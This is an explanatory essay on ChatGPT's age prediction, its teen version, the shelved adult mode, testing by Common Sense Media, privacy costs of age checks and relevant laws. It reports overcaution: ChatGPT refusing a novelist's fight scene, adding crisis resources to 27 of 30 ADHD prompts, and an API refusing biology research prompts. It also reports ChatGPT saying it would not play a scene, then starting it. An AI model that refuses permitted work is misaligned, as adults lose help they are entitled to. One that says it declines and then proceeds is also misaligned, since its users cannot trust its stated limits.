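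The prediction can override the date of birth a user gave, and it can change. An adult who has used ChatGPT for a year may get an email saying that their account now has teen protections. These reduce graphic violence; sexual, romantic or violent roleplay; and content that promotes unhealthy dieting. ChatGPT could then refuse to write a fight scene for a novelist, and it would probably be less willing to help the adult who wants to fast for ten days.

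An adult who has been given the teen protections can remove them by verifying their age with Persona, an outside company that checks a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. OpenAI then stops predicting that person's age. Adults who would rather not verify can keep using ChatGPT with the protections on.

Parental controls rely on the family instead. After a parent and a teenager link their accounts, the parent can block ChatGPT at certain hours, change some settings and receive alerts about serious danger, but cannot read the conversations. According to Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens*, the teenager chooses whether to link and can unlink at any time. The group also warned in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* that parental controls on social media fail most families because people don't understand them or don't turn them on.

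### The adult mode that OpenAI promised

OpenAI had already relaxed its rules on sexual and violent material in February 2025, in what it called a move away from "AI paternalism" (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’*). Altman was still cautious that August, when he told an interviewer he was proud that the company had not added a "sex bot avatar" to ChatGPT.

On 14 October, Altman announced on X that OpenAI would go further in December and allow "erotica for verified adults". He linked this to the principle "treat adult users like adults", according to Butts in *OpenAI's ChatGPT will soon allow 'erotica' for adults in major policy shift*. OpenAI had introduced a council of outside experts on well-being the same day. The post surprised Altman's staff, according to *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, The Decoder's summary of Wall Street Journal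 reporting.

Critics objected at once. The entrepreneur Mark Cuban doubted that OpenAI could keep minors out and predicted that parents would stop their children from using ChatGPT. Altman answered that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world". *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that Altman compared the plan to the way society treats R-rated films.

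OpenAI missed the December date and moved the launch to the first quarter of 2026. In January, it briefed the council, and all eight members reportedly opposed the plan. OpenAI had already told them that it intended to go ahead. In early March, it delayed the launch again, saying that other work mattered to more users. By then, it planned to allow explicit text but not explicit images, audio or video, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*.

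Later that month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved adult mode indefinitely. OpenAI said it wanted to research the long-term effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before making a decision. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) describes two further problems. Models trained on sexual material also wrote illegal scenarios that were hard to filter out, and some investors thought the feature would earn too little to be worth the damage to OpenAI's reputation.

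In September 2026, adult mode still had no release date and ChatGPT still restricted erotica, according to *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), an article on the Brazilian news site Crítica. Age prediction, which OpenAI had presented partly as a way to treat adults like adults, had by then been running for eight months. Adults it misclassified as teenagers had less freedom than before OpenAI made the promise.

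### Which mistakes to accept

At one point, the Journal reported, OpenAI's system took about 12 per cent of minors for adults. Around 100 million people under 18 used ChatGPT each week, so

0.12 × 100 million = 12 million

minors would have had access to adult mode. Most of them might never have asked for erotica, but a teenager who wanted it would have had a reason to pose as an adult. OpenAI replied that its system performed as well as others in the industry, and that no such system would ever be foolproof. The Next Web gives a different error rate of about 10 per cent, but does not separate minors taken for adults from adults taken for minors.

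Treating adults as minors and treating minors as adults have to be considered together, because a company can always reduce one mistake by accepting more of the other. An age prediction system typically estimates the probability that an account belongs to a minor, and the company decides how high that probability must be before it restricts the account. If it restricts every account with even a small chance of belonging to a minor, few teenagers get through, but many adults end up in the teen version.

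The table shows how this might work with a billion weekly users, of whom 100 million are minors. Only the 12 per cent error rate comes from the reporting, and the other rates are invented.

| Caution | Minors taken for adults | Adults taken for minors | Adults as a share of the teen version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 12% (12 million) | 3% (27 million) | 23% |
| Medium | 5% (5 million) | 10% (90 million) | 49% |
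| High | 1% (1 million) | 30% (270 million) | 73% |

Moving from low to high caution would keep out 11 million more minors and restrict 243 million more adults, or about 22 adults for each minor. The ratio is high partly because adults outnumber minors nine to one, so even a small error rate among adults affects many people.

Whether that is acceptable depends on how bad each mistake is, and the doctors' rule for uncertain cases applies here too. If letting a minor through is nine times as bad as restricting an adult, the company should restrict anyone with more than a 10 per cent chance of being a minor. In this example, minors also make up 10 per cent of all users, so a new account that gave no clues would be exactly at that threshold.

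The right cut-off also depends on the content. A fight scene does a fifteen-year-old little harm, so a company could show one to anyone who is probably an adult. It could require more certainty before writing erotica, where asking for proof of age makes the most sense. Altman had promised erotica to "verified adults", which sounds like an identity check, but The Next Web reports that OpenAI's approach relied on age prediction.

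If OpenAI had required proof of age from everyone who wanted erotica, the 12 per cent would have mattered much less, because teenagers the system mistook for adults would still have had no adult ID to show. Some would have borrowed an older sibling's account. But adults with no interest in erotica would never have needed to show ID, and the rest could have decided whether it was worth the trouble.

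A more accurate system would reduce both kinds of mistake, but Common Sense Media's tests in September 2026 were discouraging. Its testers registered several accounts as belonging to 19-year-olds, then wrote as if they were much younger. Over seven days, they sent about 1,000 messages on topics such as puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. ChatGPT never moved the accounts to the teen version, even when testers said they were 13 and it acknowledged their age in its replies.

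A week may be too short for a system that relies partly on an account's history. The result may also be out of date, because OpenAI has since strengthened age prediction, according to *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026). Still, if a user says they are 13, a company has good reason to check. It should ask the user to confirm their age rather than assume the statement is true, since a novelist may type "I'm 13" in the voice of a character. This would catch more children without automatically restricting the novelist.

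### Why better age checks would not be enough

OpenAI's advisers also objected that erotic chat could make adults emotionally dependent on ChatGPT. One adviser, referring to users who had died by suicide after becoming intensely attached to the chatbot, warned that OpenAI could create a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI employees were also concerned about compulsive use, a drift towards more extreme content, and users neglecting real relationships.

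Even a perfect age check would not resolve the objection that adults themselves may become dependent on a chatbot. Unlike the concern about minors, this objection is paternalistic, because it would protect adults from their own choices. An adult who is refused erotica because of teenagers can offer to prove their age, but has no similar proof to offer against a limit meant to protect them from dependence.

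The evidence for the second objection is thin. Experiments on emotional and personal conversations with chatbots have found small average effects and did not test erotica. The severe cases show that some people can be badly hurt, but they don't show how many or whether sexual content makes the harm more likely. OpenAI's decision to study the question first is defensible, as long as the company publishes the research and doesn't use it to postpone a decision indefinitely.

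Dependence is also a much greater worry with some kinds of erotica than with others. A sex scene between two invented characters is much like the rest of a novel, but a chatbot that plays the user's lover every night and remembers past conversations is far more likely to become a substitute for a partner. Altman's plans blurred this distinction, because the version of ChatGPT due that December was also supposed to act more like a friend if the user wanted it to. OpenAI could allow erotic fiction but hold back romantic roleplay with the user until it knows more about the risk of dependence.

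This would not solve every problem, since a model that writes sex scenes might still produce illegal ones, and investors might still worry about the company's reputation. But these are engineering and business reasons for limits, and OpenAI would do better to state them openly than to tell adults that the limits are for their protection.

### ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI launched the strict half of its plan as ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026. Users who say they are between 13 and 17, or whom the system estimates to be under 18, get this version automatically (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). It has stronger protections on subjects such as self-harm, eating disorders and violence. It should not use romantic language or imply that it has feelings, and it encourages students to work through their homework. An OpenAI executive said the aim is to avoid both talking down to teenagers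 and showing them unsuitable material (Ortutay, *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot*, 2026).

Common Sense Media sent ChatGPT more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch and half after, and judged the product an unacceptable risk that October. ChatGPT refused every request for explicit sexual roleplay, both before and after the launch, and this was one of the limits that mattered most to the plan for adult mode. Reviewers also thought the substance of its mental health answers was often good.

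The protections for teenagers in danger worked less well. Testers set up more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent's account and explicitly discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour, but no parent account received an alert. OpenAI responded that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, but Common Sense Media found that some of the test accounts had been linked for longer.

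The group also compared ChatGPT's answers to 201 prompts that child psychiatrists had judged serious enough to need a referral for help.

| ChatGPT's response | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Gave a hotline, a professional or another medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the teenager to involve a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

These changes are mixed, and the teen version may not have caused them, because OpenAI could have changed the underlying model between the two rounds of testing. ChatGPT also gave unnecessary crisis resources in response to 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD. So with teenagers, as with adults, ChatGPT both omits needed warnings and gives unnecessary ones.

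Other limits were easy to get around. A teenager could escape a parent's quiet hours by changing the time zone on their device. When a tester asked for a scene of a woman threatening herself with a gun, ChatGPT said it would not play the scene, then began it. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media told Harrison Dupré that the new version did not behave very differently from the old one, and that parents would have no way to see this.

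Common Sense Media wants OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until independent tests show that the protections work. It also wants OpenAI to treat users as minors unless it has verified that they are adults. This would close the gap its testers found with the 19-year-olds' accounts, but it would also require hundreds of millions of adults to prove their age or lose access, a heavy burden for limits that mostly concern a few subjects.

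OpenAI has since tightened its limits again, and not only for teenagers. At the end of October 2026, it announced that ChatGPT would stop giving teen accounts practical information about weapons and security systems, even in answer to harmless questions. An adult writing a story about a burglary could lose help with it if ChatGPT mistakes them for a teenager.

Sorting users by age can free adults only from limits that exist because of minors. Some limits have another purpose. ChatGPT will give less detail about past mass attacks, and will not, for example, reconstruct an attack or explain how the attacker got the weapons. Constantin quotes OpenAI as saying that these limits apply "regardless of a user's age or reason for asking". Even a historian of terrorism who proved their age would still face them, because they are meant to protect possible victims.

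### Services that exclude minors

Some companies have shut minors out instead of building a version for them. Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters, announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s the following month. Until then, it limited them to two hours of chat a day. Minors could still use its characters for other things, such as videos and stories. That April, Common Sense Media's *AI Companions Decoded* (2025) had concluded that nobody under 18 should use such companions.

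Anthropic's terms already required users to be at least 18, and in September 2026 the company made all of Claude unavailable to minors, according to The AI Downside's *‘I’ll Simply Cancel’* (2026), a blog post that collects users' complaints.

The two rules protect against different things. Character.AI removed only the activity most likely to create attachment, which fits the evidence that some teenagers become dependent on companions, while Anthropic's rule also stops a sixteen-year-old from asking Claude about algebra. OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* compares keeping teenagers away from AI to asking an earlier generation to avoid the internet until 18. It reports that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it in a given week for learning, information, building skills or getting things done. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this argument, since teenagers make up perhaps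 a tenth of its users, but a ban does take away a real benefit in homework help.

A company that excludes minors still has to identify them, and mistaking an adult for a minor becomes more serious. An adult whom ChatGPT misclassifies as a teenager loses access to some kinds of content, but an adults-only service that made the same mistake could lock that person out entirely. Such a service therefore has more reason to wait until it is fairly sure before it acts, and it will miss more minors as a result.

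An adults-only service does not necessarily give adults more freedom. Anthropic's developer service was much more likely than others to refuse biology research prompts, and a rule about minors does not change that. A company has to decide separately to relax its limits for adults.

### Objections to proving one's age

When Anthropic enforced its rule, some users expected it to ask for identification next. The AI Downside quotes one who would "simply cancel and use an open model" if that happened. Another pointed out that Anthropic could not work out their full name and address from their conversations, but would learn both from an ID. A few comments on a technology forum cannot show how many people would leave. But people talk to chatbots about their health, their marriages and their crimes, so it is reasonable not to want their legal names attached.

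OpenAI's arrangement partly addresses this objection. Persona deletes the selfie or ID within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an estimate of the user's age. Adults still have to trust Persona with the image for that week, and trust both companies to do what they say. Altman conceded in 2025 that asking adults for ID was "a privacy compromise", but thought it was "a worthy tradeoff" for protecting teenagers.

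Age prediction also affects privacy, even though it doesn't require anyone to upload anything. OpenAI guesses a user's age by examining what they talk about and when. Adults who dislike this can stop it by verifying their age, but verification also intrudes on their privacy, and OpenAI does not offer it on all accounts. People who want to object can email the company.

Misclassification is a separate complaint, and it probably affects young adults most. A nineteen-year-old student keeps similar hours to a seventeen-year-old, asks about similar things, and may look seventeen in a selfie. OpenAI says anyone it has moved to the teen version by mistake can verify their age at any time. This is a better appeal than users have against most refusals, because a date of birth settles the matter. But the adult has to correct OpenAI's mistake, and an adult who does not read the email may not know why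 ChatGPT has become more cautious.

Checks can also exclude adults who have no valid ID, although Persona accepts several kinds, including residency permits and employment authorisation cards. In countries where a selfie is enough, lacking an ID may not matter. In Italy, where Persona may ask for both a selfie and an ID, an adult whose only document is an expired passport could be stuck in the teen version. That would hardly affect someone who only wants help with a spreadsheet, but a novelist could be unable to use the chatbot for part of their work.

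Most Americans in the Common Sense Media survey wanted age checks for AI services, so most adults may accept the inconvenience. Tech Policy Press' *Teen safety is the price of admission for OpenAI and its peers* questions whether safety and privacy have to conflict as much as OpenAI suggests. An outside company could reduce the conflict by confirming only that a user is over 18, without passing on the date of birth. That would be enough for OpenAI, because its rules for adults don't depend on their exact age.

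### What the law requires

Few laws require companies to check the age of every user of a general chatbot. Most require special treatment for users the company knows are minors, or age checks for pornography.

California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, is an example of the first kind. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must tell the user that they are talking to an AI, remind them to take a break at least every three hours, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images. The law's definition of companion chatbots may be broad enough to cover general assistants. Common Sense Media notes that another new California law will require companies to turn off settings such as personalised advertising for teenagers. Italy goes further for younger children, and since October 2025 has required parental consent for under-14s to use AI.

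Laws on pornography are stricter about proof of age. Texas and many other American states require age checks on websites that carry a lot of sexual material, and the US Supreme Court upheld the Texas law in 2025. That law applies only where more than a third of a site's content is sexual material harmful to minors, so it probably wouldn't cover a general assistant that sometimes writes erotica. Britain's Online Safety Act requires effective age checks from services that publish pornography, including AI-generated pornography, though as passed in 2023 this duty did not cover text-only content. Australian safety codes that took effect in March 2026 impose similar duties on AI services, including companion chatbots.

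The wording of these laws affects how companies treat adults. If a duty applies only when a company knows that a user is a minor, the company has little legal reason to find out and leaves adults alone. A company that can be punished for every minor who gains access has a reason to restrict anyone whose age it is unsure about. When Italy's regulator threatened Luka with a fine over minors' access to Replika, Luka removed erotic roleplay for adults in every country.
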